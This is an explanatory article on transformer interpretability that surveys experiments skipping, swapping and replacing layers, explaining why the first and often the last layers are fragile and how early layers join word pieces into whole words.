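# Why the first and last layers of a transformer cannot be skipped or swapped

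## How layers build on one another, and what skipping or swapping one does

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. It has a stack of layers between its input and output. The layers share one design, but each has its own learned weights. The smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-2 family has 12 layers and the largest has 48.

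Researchers remove, repeat and reorder the layers of trained models without further training, partly to learn what the layers do and partly to reduce the computation the models need. Disturbing a single middle layer usually has surprisingly little effect, but disturbing the first layer has a large one, and in many models so does disturbing the last. This difference is odd given how layers pass on their results.

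### From a token to a prediction

Suppose a text has reached the token "Barack". The model looks the token up in a table, the embedding, and gets a vector, which in GPT-2 Medium is a list of 1,024 numbers. Call it h(0). Layer 0 computes a second vector from h(0) and adds it, layer 1 does the same with the sum, and so on up the stack. With f_l for whatever layer l computes, every layer follows one equation:

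h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

f_l has two steps. In the attention step, the model computes weights over the current token and the tokens before it, then adds the weighted mixture drawn from their vectors to the current token's vector. Only this step moves information between tokens, so it is how an earlier "President" can affect the vector at "Barack". Strictly, then, h(l) stands for the vectors of all the tokens together. The feed-forward step, or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the two steps as a = Attention(Norm(h)) and m = MLP(Norm(h + a)), so f_l(h) is a + m. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a step uses it, but the step's output is added to the unscaled vector. Some models, such as the Pythia family from the research group EleutherAI, give both steps the same input,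 and f_l covers that arrangement too.

Because layers only ever add, the vector that leaves the last of L layers is a plain sum:

h(L) = h(0) + f_0(h(0)) + f_1(h(1)) + … + f_(L−1)(h(L−1))

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays there for all later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative, and the paper reports hints that some neurons do this. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares the arrangement to a program without loops, in which each line can use everything that earlier lines stored.

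After the last layer, the model rescales the vector once more (the final normalization) and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A model with no layers could still make predictions, since the embedding would go straight to the unembedding, but it could learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

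### Skipping, swapping and replacing

Skipping layer s, which many papers call zero ablation, means setting h(s+1) = h(s), so the layer adds nothing and the next layer receives the previous layer's output. Mean ablation is a gentler variant that replaces the layer's output with its average. The usual reason for preferring the average, given in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), is that a zero may give later components input unlike any in their training, even when the missing part was irrelevant to the task.

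Swapping layers a and b means running each in the other's position, so both still run once. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, ran layer l+1 before layer l for every neighbouring pair in their models. Replacing layer a with layer b means overwriting a's weights with a copy of b's. Position a then computes h(a+1) = h(a) + f_b(h(a)), position b runs as before, and f_a never runs.

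Either layer in a pair can replace the other, so Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, scores each pair by the worse of its two replacements. In the pretrained models Garcia tested, swapping two layers did less damage than replacing one with the other, as one might expect, since a swap keeps both layers. In several small models that Garcia trained from scratch, the average ratio between the two kinds of damage showed the reverse, so the two tests are not interchangeable.

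Skipping layer s does two kinds of damage. The final vector loses f_s(h(s)) from its sum, and every later layer works on a changed input, so its addition changes too. Csordás and colleagues measured the second effect in Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on ten school-level maths problems. They skipped each layer in turn and recorded the largest relative change in what each later layer added. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed later additions strongly. Skipping one in the second half hardly changed them but hurt the output about as much, so most of that damage came from losing the layer's own addition.

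### When the order of two layers matters

Take two neighbouring layers, a and then b, with input x. In normal order the result is

x + f_a(x) + f_b(x + f_a(x))

and in swapped order it is

x + f_b(x) + f_a(x + f_b(x)).

Subtract the second from the first. The x cancels, and the remaining terms fall into two groups:

[f_b(x + f_a(x)) − f_b(x)] − [f_a(x + f_b(x)) − f_a(x)]

The first bracket is the change in b's addition when a runs first, and the second is the change in a's addition when b runs first. If both are close to zero, the swap barely changes the output, however large the additions are. The swap also has no effect when the two brackets are equal, as they are when a and b compute the same function.

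Suppose a model uses one number in place of a vector, and layer b adds max(0, x − 5) to its input x, so it adds nothing when x is 5 or less. In the first case, the input to layer a is 1 and the layer adds nine times its input. In the second, the input to layer a is 10 and the layer adds a tenth of its input.

| | x = 1, f_a(x) = 9x | x = 10, f_a(x) = 0.1x |
|---|---|---|
| Normal order (a, then b) | 15 | 17 |
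| Swapped (b, then a) | 10 | 16.5 |
| Layer a skipped | 1 | 15 |
| Layer a replaced by a copy of b | 1 | 25 |
| Layer b replaced by a copy of a | 100 | 12.1 |

In the first case, b adds to the number only after layer a has raised it from 1 to 10. If b runs first, it adds nothing, so swapping the layers gives the same result as skipping b. Skipping a lowers the result by 14, of which 9 is a's own addition and 5 is the addition b would have made. Here a resembles a first layer, whose output the rest of the stack depends on. In the second case, the input is well past b's threshold whether or not a has run, and swapping the layers changes the result by only 0.5. This is more like a middle layer, which makes a small adjustment to a vector that is already usable.

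When the additions are small, the difference between the two orders is approximately f_b′(x)·f_a(x) − f_a′(x)·f_b(x), where the prime marks a derivative (a matrix, when x is a vector). Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) prove this for an attention step and a feed-forward step in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, and Garcia uses the same expression for whole layers. In the second case it gives 1 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is exact. The approximation is unreliable when a layer makes a large addition. In the first case it gives zero, but the true difference is 5, because the formula uses only b's slope at x = 1, where b is flat, and doesn't account for a carrying the number over the threshold.

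For each layer of GPT-2 Medium, Garcia estimated the largest factor by which a small change in the layer's input is scaled in what the layer adds to the residual stream. The factor was about 17.7 for layer 0, roughly 0.75 to 1.8 across most of the stack, and 2.2 for the last layer. In Pythia-410M it was about 15 for layer 0, between 1 and 1.5 around layers 6 to 12, and 12.3 for the last layer. These estimates use ten prompts per layer and describe the input change with the largest effect. They measure only a layer's sensitivity to its own input, not how much later layers need its output. Still, they fit the idea that an end layer run in the wrong place can go badly wrong where a middle layer would not.

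Mudarisov and colleagues tested the role of dependence more directly, inside single layers. They measured how much the feed-forward output changes when attention's addition is missing from its input, then ran both steps of selected layers on the same input instead of one after the other. In GPT-2 Large, doing this to the 18 layers with the weakest dependence raised the loss, the model's average prediction error, by 0.02, compared with 0.29 for four layers with the strongest. The experiment ran steps within a layer in parallel rather than swapping whole layers, but the first bracket of the swap formula measures the same sort of dependence.

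### Measuring the damage

Most of the experiments compare the altered model's probabilities with the original's, usually by KL divergence. This is the sum over all tokens t of p(t) · ln(p(t)/q(t)), where p(t) is the original probability of token t and q(t) is the altered one. It is measured in nats, and identical predictions give zero. For replacements, Garcia treats an average below 0.05 as negligible and one of 0.10 or more as a sign that two layers compute different things. The average can be low even when the divergence on some prompts is high. Layers 4 and 5, the most interchangeable pair in GPT-2 Medium, had a mean of 0.036 but reached 0.25 on the worst prompt.

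Top-1 agreement is cruder. It is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, without comparing its predictions to the original model's. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token, and perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 19, roughly what GPT-2 Medium scores on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. Perplexity also depends on how much text the model gets at once, so only values from the same set-up are comparable.

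These measures can disagree, which matters most at the end of the network. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of three tokens gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Shrinking all the logits to a tenth of their size keeps the tokens in the same order but changes the probabilities to about 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. Top-1 agreement is still perfect, but KL divergence is about 0.55 nats, and if the first token is always the right one, perplexity rises from 1.1 to 2.5. Anything that alters the scale of the logits can have this effect, including the loss of entropy neurons, which are late neurons that adjust the model's confidence in a prediction while hardly changing the ranking of tokens.

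Top-1 agreement can also overstate the damage. When two tokens are nearly tied for first, a tiny change in their probabilities can flip the top choice while adding almost no KL divergence.

### Why the ends are a puzzle

The idea of deleting layers from a trained network came from image recognition. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studied residual networks, image classifiers whose blocks add to a running sum as transformer layers do. Deleting a single block from a 54-block network caused no noticeable change in accuracy, except for a modest loss at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a conventional 15-layer network without the running sum, deleting any one layer reduced performance to chance. Shuffling the residual network's blocks increased errors gradually with the amount of shuffling.

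They explained the contrast by counting paths. Information can go through each block or around it, so n blocks give 2^n routes from input to output, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact. Without the running sum there is only one route, and deleting any block breaks it. Lad and colleagues suspect that language models are protected in a similar way, because the residual stream lets training build many shallow sub-networks that work in parallel, none of them essential.

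Path-counting alone doesn't explain why the first and last layers are less expendable than the rest, because every layer lies on exactly half the paths. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletions in a transformer and found that only the very first layer was crucial. Veit and colleagues had already found the first layer exceptionally important in image networks. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) found that both the lower and the final layers behave differently from a largely uniform middle. Lad and colleagues saw catastrophic damage at the first layer in both GPT-2 and Pythia models. Swapping the last layer with its neighbour also caused catastrophic damage in Pythia models, but not in GPT-2.

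Layer 0 works on bare embeddings, and its addition is part of the input of every other layer. The last layer's addition goes straight to the final normalization and the unembedding, so no later layer can compensate for an error. These facts don't establish what goes wrong when a layer is skipped or swapped. Layer 0 might do work on the identity of each token that no other layer can do. Early layers might also set up attention sinks (tokens, usually the first, that draw much of the attention) and massive activations (enormous values in those tokens' vectors) on which later layers rely. Or the later layers might fail because they never received input altered in this way during training. The first case in the table is consistent with all three explanations. At x = 1 layer b adds nothing, but we can't tell from this whether it lacked a result it needed or only received an input outside its working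 range.

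## What was measured when the first or last layer was skipped or swapped

Skipping the first layer has ruined the performance of nearly every language model tested this way. The effect of changing the last layer varies with the model and with whether the experimenters skipped the layer, swapped it with its neighbour or overwrote it with a copy of another layer.

### The first deletion experiments

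After deleting single blocks from their 54-block image network, Veit and colleagues deleted several at random. The error rate rose smoothly with the number removed. With ten blocks gone, the network misclassified only about one image in five, although about a thousandth of the routes through it remained (2^44 of 2^54). The paper gives this fraction as a millionth, which appears to be a mistake.

Deleting blocks at random is a poor way to find one that matters far more than the others. If ten of 54 blocks are deleted at random, any particular block is missing in fewer than one draw in five, so the average can look smooth even when such a block exists. Deleting blocks one at a time avoids this problem.

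*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tested a transformer by skipping one layer at a time. The paper is mainly about reading a provisional prediction out of every layer, and it treats each layer as a small correction to that prediction. On that view, the model should still work without any one layer, but the first layer was an exception and the only one that proved crucial.

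Another reason for caution about zero ablation, according to the same paper, is that the rest of the network may come to rely on a layer's average addition as a constant. Skipping the layer removes that constant along with the part that depends on the text.

### Sixteen language models

Lad and colleagues ran the broadest set of skips and swaps. Their 2024 paper covered GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models. The 2025 NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. In total, it covered 16 models in five families, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

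The test text was one million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which also contains text of the kind GPT-2 was trained on, so unfamiliar text can't explain failures in those two model families. Each layer l was skipped in one run over the full million tokens and swapped with layer l+1 in another. The measurements were KL divergence, loss, top-1 agreement and the change in entropy.

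Layers were skipped by zero ablation, even though mean ablation is gentler, because zero ablation makes skipping and swapping directly comparable. For example, swapping layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1-2-4-3-5, while skipping layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5. The only difference is that the swap still runs layer 3, one place late. If the swap does less damage than the skip, layer 3 is still contributing something useful in its late position.

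Skipping or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Lad and colleagues found that the resulting predictions had very high entropy, which means the models spread probability over many tokens instead of putting it all on the same token whatever the text. Entropy is the sum over tokens of −p · ln(p). GPT-2 and Pythia have vocabularies of roughly 50,000 tokens, so their entropy can range from zero, when one token has all the probability, to about 10.8 nats, when every token is equally likely.

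This also gives a sense of scale for KL divergence. The divergence of a flat prediction from the original is the maximum entropy minus the original's entropy. If a model's predictions average about 3 nats of entropy, a flat prediction would be almost 8 nats away from them on average.

Swapping the last layer ruined Pythia models but not GPT-2. Pythia's predictions became flat and high-entropy, much like those produced by disturbing the first layer. Lad and colleagues tentatively attribute GPT-2's greater tolerance to dropout in training and to smaller layers.

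Swapping the first two or last two layers disturbs both, so any damage could come from either one. When the last two are swapped, the last layer receives a vector without its neighbour's addition. The neighbour receives a vector that already contains the last layer's addition, and its own output goes straight to the final normalization. When the first two are swapped, layer 1 receives bare embeddings and layer 0 receives vectors that layer 1 has already processed. Skipping layer 0 also gives layer 1 bare embeddings, so the two tests share that disturbance.

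The KL, top-1 and entropy curves cover only the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The other eight of the 16 models were measured only by accuracy on three benchmarks: HellaSwag, which asks for the sensible continuation of a passage, ARC-Easy, which consists of school science questions, and LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Accuracy generally collapsed when the first or last layer was skipped or swapped, and held up for the layers in between. Accuracy is a less sensitive measure of damage than the curves, since on a multiple-choice test it can't fall much below guessing however badly the model is damaged.

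According to the abstract, models keep 72 to 95 per cent of their original top-1 accuracy. That range must describe an average or a typical layer, because accuracy falls far outside it when the first layer is disturbed.

In the middle of the stack, swapping two adjacent layers did less damage than skipping one of them. Lad and colleagues took this as evidence that some layers' operations can run in either order, though they wanted more experiments before concluding it. They also measured the cosine similarity between what each layer added before and after a swap in two models of similar size, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

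Feed-forward and attention steps mostly kept adding in a similar direction after moving one place. This is consistent with the bracketed terms in the swap formula being small, although cosine similarity doesn't measure changes in the vectors' length. In the first half of the network, a feed-forward step that moved earlier also added something close to what the displaced layer normally adds there. In the second half, each feed-forward step kept its own direction, roughly at right angles to those of its neighbours. So late layers can tolerate a swap even when they do different jobs.

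### How many layers at each end are fragile

Llama2-7B has more than one fragile layer at each end. Sun and colleagues skipped each of its 32 layers in turn, and also switched each layer with the next, testing the model on an open version of LAMBADA. Skipping early layers was catastrophic, but the model was fairly robust to skipping or switching later layers, except for the last few.

The paper counted the layers at each end by comparing the residual stream at different depths using average cosine similarity, which showed beginning, middle and ending groups. Llama2-7B had two beginning layers and two ending layers. The 40-layer Llama2-13B had three beginning layers and one or two ending layers. Its number of beginning layers is slightly uncertain because the paper also lists layer 0 and layers 1 to 3 as separate groups, which would make four. Across model sizes, the beginning and middle groups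 grew in proportion to the total number of layers.

Similarity between vectors doesn't measure how much skipping or switching a layer harms the model. Sun and colleagues consider high similarity weaker evidence that two layers share a space than low similarity is that they don't. They trust their grouping of Llama2-7B's layers mainly because it matches the results of skipping and switching. They didn't run those single-layer tests on Llama2-13B, so its numbers come from similarity alone.

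A few very large values can also dominate comparisons of whole vectors. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found two such dimensions in Pythia 12B, which appear at layer 4 and control how similar the layers look. Removing them turned the apparent break between early and later layers into a gradual drift. A sharp boundary in a similarity plot may therefore come from a couple of outlying values rather than a general change in how the model represents text. The paper also found that the pattern of variation in the vectors often changes sharply at the final layer, which fits a distinct group of ending layers.

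Sun and colleagues also altered blocks of middle layers while leaving both ends alone. They skipped the block, ran it in reverse, ran it in random order (averaging results over ten orders) and ran all its layers in parallel on the same input. Performance fell gradually as the block grew, except on school maths problems when the layers ran in parallel. Random order did less harm than reverse order, and mathematical and abstract reasoning tasks suffered earliest. Replacing every layer in the block with a copy of the centre layer did the most harm, much more than skipping the block.

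The experiments on BERT-Large, a 24-layer model that reads a text in both directions and does not generate it word by word, skipped or rearranged only blocks of middle layers, so they provide no evidence about the first or last layer. They support the claim that the middle layers are robust, though the standard BERT evaluation includes some further training on each task, which gives the altered model a chance to adapt.

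Sun and colleagues note that two earlier studies, one of image transformers and one of pruning in language models, also found a substantial loss from dropping the first few layers, so this loss is not limited to the Llama family or to text.

### Replacement in GPT-2 Medium

Garcia's map of the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium is the most detailed for a single model. Garcia scored all 276 possible pairs by replacing one layer with the other, using 100 prompts of 128 tokens. Each score is the worse result of the two directions, so readers can't tell from it which layer was the poorer substitute.

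The score for layers 0 and 1 was 2.60 nats, about 70 times that of the closest pair, layers 4 and 5. Eighteen pairs scored below 0.05, and 98, just over a third of all pairs, scored below 0.10. Layers 4 to 8 were the most interchangeable, within a looser group that ran from 3 to 12. On a different set of prompts, 500 passages of Wikipedia text, layers 1 and 2 were the closest neighbouring pair in the model. The fragile zone at the start of GPT-2 Medium is therefore probably just layer 0, compared with two layers in Llama2-7B.

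Garcia's account of the last layer contradicts itself. Garcia reports that all pairs involving layer 0 or layer 23 exceed 2.0 nats, but also that 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs are below 0.10, with layers 0 and 1 the only exception. Both can't be true, because layers 22 and 23 are neighbours.

The map of all 276 scores doesn't settle the matter, because its colours stop at 0.5 nats, so a score of 0.6 looks the same as one of 2.6. Its caption puts the largest distances at layer 0 and at the late boundary, which leans towards the first statement. Two other details favour the second. The description of the neighbouring-pair scores mentions a large spike only at layers 0 and 1, and a close-up of the remaining pairs, made to show small differences, runs as far as layers 22 and 23. In GPT-2 Large, 34 of the 35 neighbouring pairs are below 0.10, so at most one pair can be a bad match, and Garcia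 places that exception at layer 0. Layer 23 is probably a poor match for distant layers but a tolerable one for layer 22. Without a printed value this is a guess, and the 2.0 figure shouldn't count as evidence that GPT-2's last layer is irreplaceable.

The scores are also inconsistent with each other. For the ten closest pairs, Garcia lists both the worse-direction score and the average of the two directions, and the averages lie between 0.0004 and 0.0021. The average of two non-negative numbers is at least half the larger one, so a pair with a worse score of 0.036 must average at least 0.018. The two columns therefore can't come from the same calculation. The exact values deserve less trust, but the contrast between 2.60 and a few hundredths is large enough to hold despite this.

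Garcia also skipped layers in GPT-2 Medium, where the effect clearly depended on position. Skipping layer 5, 13 or 15 alone raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.2 to between 20.2 and 20.4, an increase of 5 to 6.5 per cent. Skipping all three raised it by 22.3 per cent, somewhat more than the 17 per cent sum of the separate increases. Skipping one randomly chosen layer raised it by 5.2 per cent on average over five trials, so none of those trials can have skipped layer 0.

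Garcia then removed the layer whose scores marked it as least replaceable, almost certainly layer 0 given the spike at layers 0 and 1. Perplexity rose to 9,861. A model that gave every token the same probability would score about 50,000. The loss was 9.2 nats without the layer, compared with 3.0 for the intact model and 10.8 for the uniform one, so removing the layer eliminated about four fifths of the model's advantage over uniform guessing.

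On six benchmarks with 200 questions each, skipping layer 5 lowered average accuracy from 0.480 to 0.464, and skipping layer 0, the first layer, lowered it to 0.300. Garcia describes the second result as keeping 62.5 per cent of the original accuracy, but this overstates how well the model still worked, because blind guessing would average about 0.29. Two of the benchmarks offer two answers per question, three offer four, and the sixth, LAMBADA, gives no realistic chance of guessing right. Skipping layer 0 lowered accuracy on LAMBADA from 0.490 to zero, so across all six benchmarks the model did about as well as guessing.

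Replacing layer 5 with a copy of layer 4 raised perplexity by 6.6 per cent, slightly more than the 5.1 per cent rise from removing layer 5. Sun and colleagues found a much larger difference in the same direction when they used copies of the centre layer.

Whether the middle layers are interchangeable depends partly on the model's depth. In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, only one neighbouring pair scored below 0.10, and the best pair in the 12-layer Pythia-160M scored 0.778. Even the 48-layer GPT-2 XL has a spike of 0.832 at layer 13, which divides its interchangeable layers into two groups.

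### Agreement at the first layer, disagreement at the last

In the table, effects in nats are KL divergences from the original model, and a dash means the experiment has no separate result for that position.

| Model | Intervention | Effect at the first layer | Effect at the last layer | Effect in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54-block image network, Veit and colleagues | Skip one block | Exceptionally important | – | No noticeable change, except a modest loss where resolution drops |
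| Transformer, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* | Skip one layer | Crucial | Not crucial | Not crucial |
| GPT-2, four sizes, Lad and colleagues | Swap neighbours | Catastrophic, high entropy | Predictions largely intact | Mild, less than a skip |
| Pythia, four sizes, Lad and colleagues | Swap neighbours | Catastrophic, high entropy | Catastrophic, high entropy | Mild, less than a skip |
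| Llama2-7B, Sun and colleagues | Skip one layer or switch neighbours | Catastrophic skips, about two layers | Fragile, about two layers | Fairly robust |
| BERT-Large, Sun and colleagues | Skip or reorder a middle block | – | – | Gradual decline |
| GPT-2 Medium, Garcia | Replace one layer with another | 2.60 nats for layers 0 and 1 | Contradictory: above 2.0 or below 0.10 nats | 0.036 nats for the closest pair |
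| GPT-2 Medium, Garcia | Skip one layer | LAMBADA accuracy from 0.490 to zero | – | Perplexity up 5 to 6.5 per cent |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Garcia | Swap neighbours | Below 0.10 nats | Below 0.10 nats | 0.001 nats for the closest pair |

For language models, the best-supported result is that skipping the first layer damages the model. This appears in different model families, in both sequential and parallel layer designs, and under measures as different as KL divergence and benchmark accuracy. The teams also used different text and code, so a fault in one set-up is unlikely to be the cause.

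Swapping the first layer with the second is nearly as damaging as skipping it in most models, but Llama-3.1-8B, in the bottom row of the table, is an exception. Garcia found that all 31 swaps of neighbouring layers in this model, including the first two and the last two, stayed below 0.10 nats. This is hard to reconcile with the catastrophic first-layer swaps that Lad and colleagues report, although their Llama models were the smaller 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2. Garcia's test used only 100 prompts of 64 tokens, and the paper gives the number of swaps below 0.05 as 31 in one place and 26 in another, so the result needs repeating with a fuller test. If it holds up, at least one large model needs its first layer to run but can tolerate having it run second.

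Replacing a layer at the start also harms some models less than others. In BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with the same number of layers as GPT-2 Medium, Garcia's score for layers 0 and 1 was roughly 0.10 nats, 25 times smaller than in GPT-2 Medium. A replacement test runs one of the two layers twice, so this doesn't show that BLOOM would work without both layers or with one skipped.

Studies agree less about the last layer. Lad and colleagues provide the clearest contrast, because they applied the same swap to GPT-2 and Pythia, on the same text, with the same measures. The other results are harder to compare because they come from skips. The tuned-lens deletions did not list the last layer as crucial, but when Garcia removed the last layer of Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 72.3 per cent, the second-largest increase from removing any single layer in that model. A swap keeps what the last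 layer adds and a skip does not, so a model could tolerate one but not the other. Only studies that run both on the same model can separate the two kinds of damage.

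## The view that the first layers finish building each token's identity

Layer 0 is the only layer whose input comes straight from the embedding table. Lad and colleagues use this to explain why skipping it ruins a model. They propose that layer 0 extends the embedding. In their account, the table gives each token a rough vector, and layer 0 converts it into the form that the later layers learned to use in training. Without layer 0, all tokens reach layer 1 in their rough form, and no later layer converts them.

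Lad and colleagues inferred this role from the collapse, so the collapse can't also count as evidence for it. Evidence has to come from what the early layers do in intact models and from experiments that remove only part of their work.

### How four word pieces become one word

The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, often splits words at places unrelated to their meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the Llama-2-7b tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces means north or east, and "astern" is a sailing term for "behind".

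Each token's embedding doesn't depend on the rest of the text, so "he" starts with the same vector here as in any other word that contains this token.

Next, the feed-forward step of layer 0 adds another vector to each token's vector. Each neuron in this step responds to a pattern in the input and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response. Inputs to the middle layers vary widely, but inputs to layer 0 come from a table with a limited number of rows. The first feed-forward step can therefore act almost like another lookup table, with one entry per token. An entry can hold facts about the token that the raw embedding lacks, and it can place them in directions that the weights of later layers respond to.

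GPT-2 especially needs this because it uses the same matrix for the embedding and the unembedding. Without any layers in between, the logit for token b after token a would be, apart from a rescaling, the dot product of their embedding vectors, which is the same whichever token comes first. The model couldn't give "Obama" a high score after "Barack" without also favouring "Barack" after "Obama". It would also tend to predict that each token repeats, since the dot product of a vector with itself is usually large. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) discusses both problems. Layer 0's output can break the symmetry. But Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices and still collapse without their first layer, so the shared matrix can't be the whole reason.

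Attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so "astern" is the first position where all four pieces of the word are available. Attention copies information from "n", "ort" and "he" into the vector at "astern", and feed-forward steps use the combination to add a vector for the whole word. Researchers call this process detokenization. GPT-2 and Llama models run attention before the feed-forward step in every layer, so attention can start joining the pieces before the first feed-forward step.

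### How much of layer 0 depends only on the current token

In the 2025 version of their paper, Lad and colleagues write that the first layer is "only" a function of the current token. This is too broad. It holds for the feed-forward step alone, and only in models that run attention and feed-forward in parallel, such as Pythia. In those models layer 0 computes

h(1) = h(0) + Attention(Norm(h(0))) + MLP(Norm(h(0)))

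The last term depends only on the token's own embedding. One could compute it once for each token in the vocabulary and then look it up in a table without changing the model's output. The attention term still mixes in earlier tokens, so the layer as a whole depends on context.

In GPT-2 and Llama models, the feed-forward step also receives attention's output, so earlier tokens affect everything that layer 0 adds. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for the token's position before layer 0, so even h(0) depends on where the token is.

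The first layer's computation is context-free until attention mixes information between tokens. *LaCache* (2026) uses this to speed up diffusion language models, which refine a block of text over several steps instead of writing it strictly from left to right. When a token stays the same from one step to the next, the method reuses its stored embedding and its first-layer queries, keys and values, which are the vectors that attention compares and mixes. These depend only on the token and its position. The method doesn't store the output of the mixing, because that depends on the other tokens.

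The mixing in layer 0 matters for detokenization, at least in GPT-2 Small. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* by analyzing only the model's weights, without running any text through it. Each layer of GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads, which work in parallel and have their own weights. A head computes a score for every earlier token and turns the scores into attention weights. Since the input to layer 0 is a token vector plus a position vector, the score splits exactly into six terms. One compares the two tokens, one compares their positions, two compare a token with a position, and two depend only on the earlier token or its position.

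The token-to-token term picks out plausible word partners. When the current token is "iens", head 7 ranks "sap" with a space before it (as in "sapiens") first out of 50,257 tokens and "Al" (as in "Aliens") second. For "tarian", head 4 ranks "Liber" first. Kamoda and colleagues checked how well each head's ranking matched the pairs of neighbouring tokens that are frequent in a large collection of web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 scored 0.88 and the lowest-scoring head 0.29. Some of the low-scoring heads behave differently. Head 1, for instance, gives its highest scores to copies of the current token.

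The two purely positional terms favour nearby tokens. Together with the other terms, they direct attention to tokens that are both close and related, as joining word pieces requires.

These scores describe where attention would go, not what the model does with the result. Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a single-token word has no pieces to join, so something must switch off the attention to its neighbours, and their analysis doesn't explain how. Still, the finding rules out the broad claim for GPT-2. Skipping its first layer removes some early joining as well as information about single tokens.

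*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) found that, in small models (124 million parameters) with an ordinary tokenizer, the embedding table put members of the same word family near each other, but the first two layers replaced this arrangement with one that reflected the contexts in which tokens occur. This complicates the view, because layers that only finished building each token's identity might be expected to keep or sharpen the word families.

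### Signs that early layers join word pieces

For each layer, Lad and colleagues measured the average attention weight on the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. Attention was heavily concentrated on nearby tokens in the early layers, and less so in deeper layers. Detokenization would produce this pattern, but attention to neighbours is also useful for grammar.

More specific evidence comes from subjoiner heads, attention heads that connect the pieces of one word. Lad and colleagues built sequences of 16 tokens in which the last four formed a single word, such as "refurbishments" or "circumnavigate", and compared them with sequences that didn't end in such a word. In layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, head 5 moved information from the earlier pieces of the word to the last one. The last piece attended most to the first piece and less to each piece after that. In "northeastern", for example, the last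 piece "astern" would attend most to the first piece "n". This pattern didn't appear in the comparison sequences.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied what happens to the pieces afterwards, mostly in Llama2-7B. They argue that the model has an inner lexicon, a store of whole words that includes words missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary.

They first tested whether the model's vectors distinguish real words from nonsense. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made non-words by shuffling the tokens, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. A simple classifier labelled the vector at the last token according to its nearest neighbours. It did little better than chance in the first few layers, improved sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent accuracy at layer 13. When the classifier used the second-to-last token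 instead, accuracy reached only 61 per cent. This suggests that the signal comes from a completed word and not just from tokens that often occur together.

Next, they split words that normally have their own token, turning "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with every row of the input embedding table. By layer 15, the closest row was the original whole word in more than 80 per cent of cases. For words with typos, which the tokenizer breaks into unusual pieces, the closest row was the correct word about 40 per cent of the time.

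Genuine multi-token words have no row of their own, so Kaplan and colleagues tested them differently, by giving the model a prompt that asked it to repeat a word and putting the vector from the word's last token in the word's place. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64 per cent of cases. For 22.6 per cent of the words, no layer's vector worked, so the inner lexicon seems to have gaps.

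Across 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first token in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to about 90 per cent. Single-token words attended less to the token before them in the early layers and more in the later ones.

Feucht and colleagues found possible further evidence of the same process. For each layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that tried to identify either the current token or a nearby one from a vector. On most tokens, the probes could still identify these tokens after the early layers. On the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy dropped sharply within the early layers, even for the current token. They interpret this as the model overwriting information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word or name.

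They turned the effect into a score and used it to list the items in each model's implicit vocabulary. On Wikipedia text, 44.9 per cent of the sequences recovered from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or named entities, but the method found less than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, no more than 5 per cent of the recovered sequences belonged to either group, though some of the others were set phrases such as "thank you for your understanding". There is no agreed list of what a model treats as one unit, so it's hard to tell how much of the mismatch comes from the method. Also, a failed linear probe shows only that the token's identity is no longer available in a simple form.

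### Does losing this work cause the collapse?

An attention pattern indicates where information can flow, and a successful probe indicates what an outside classifier can extract, but only an intervention can establish that the model would fail without that information.

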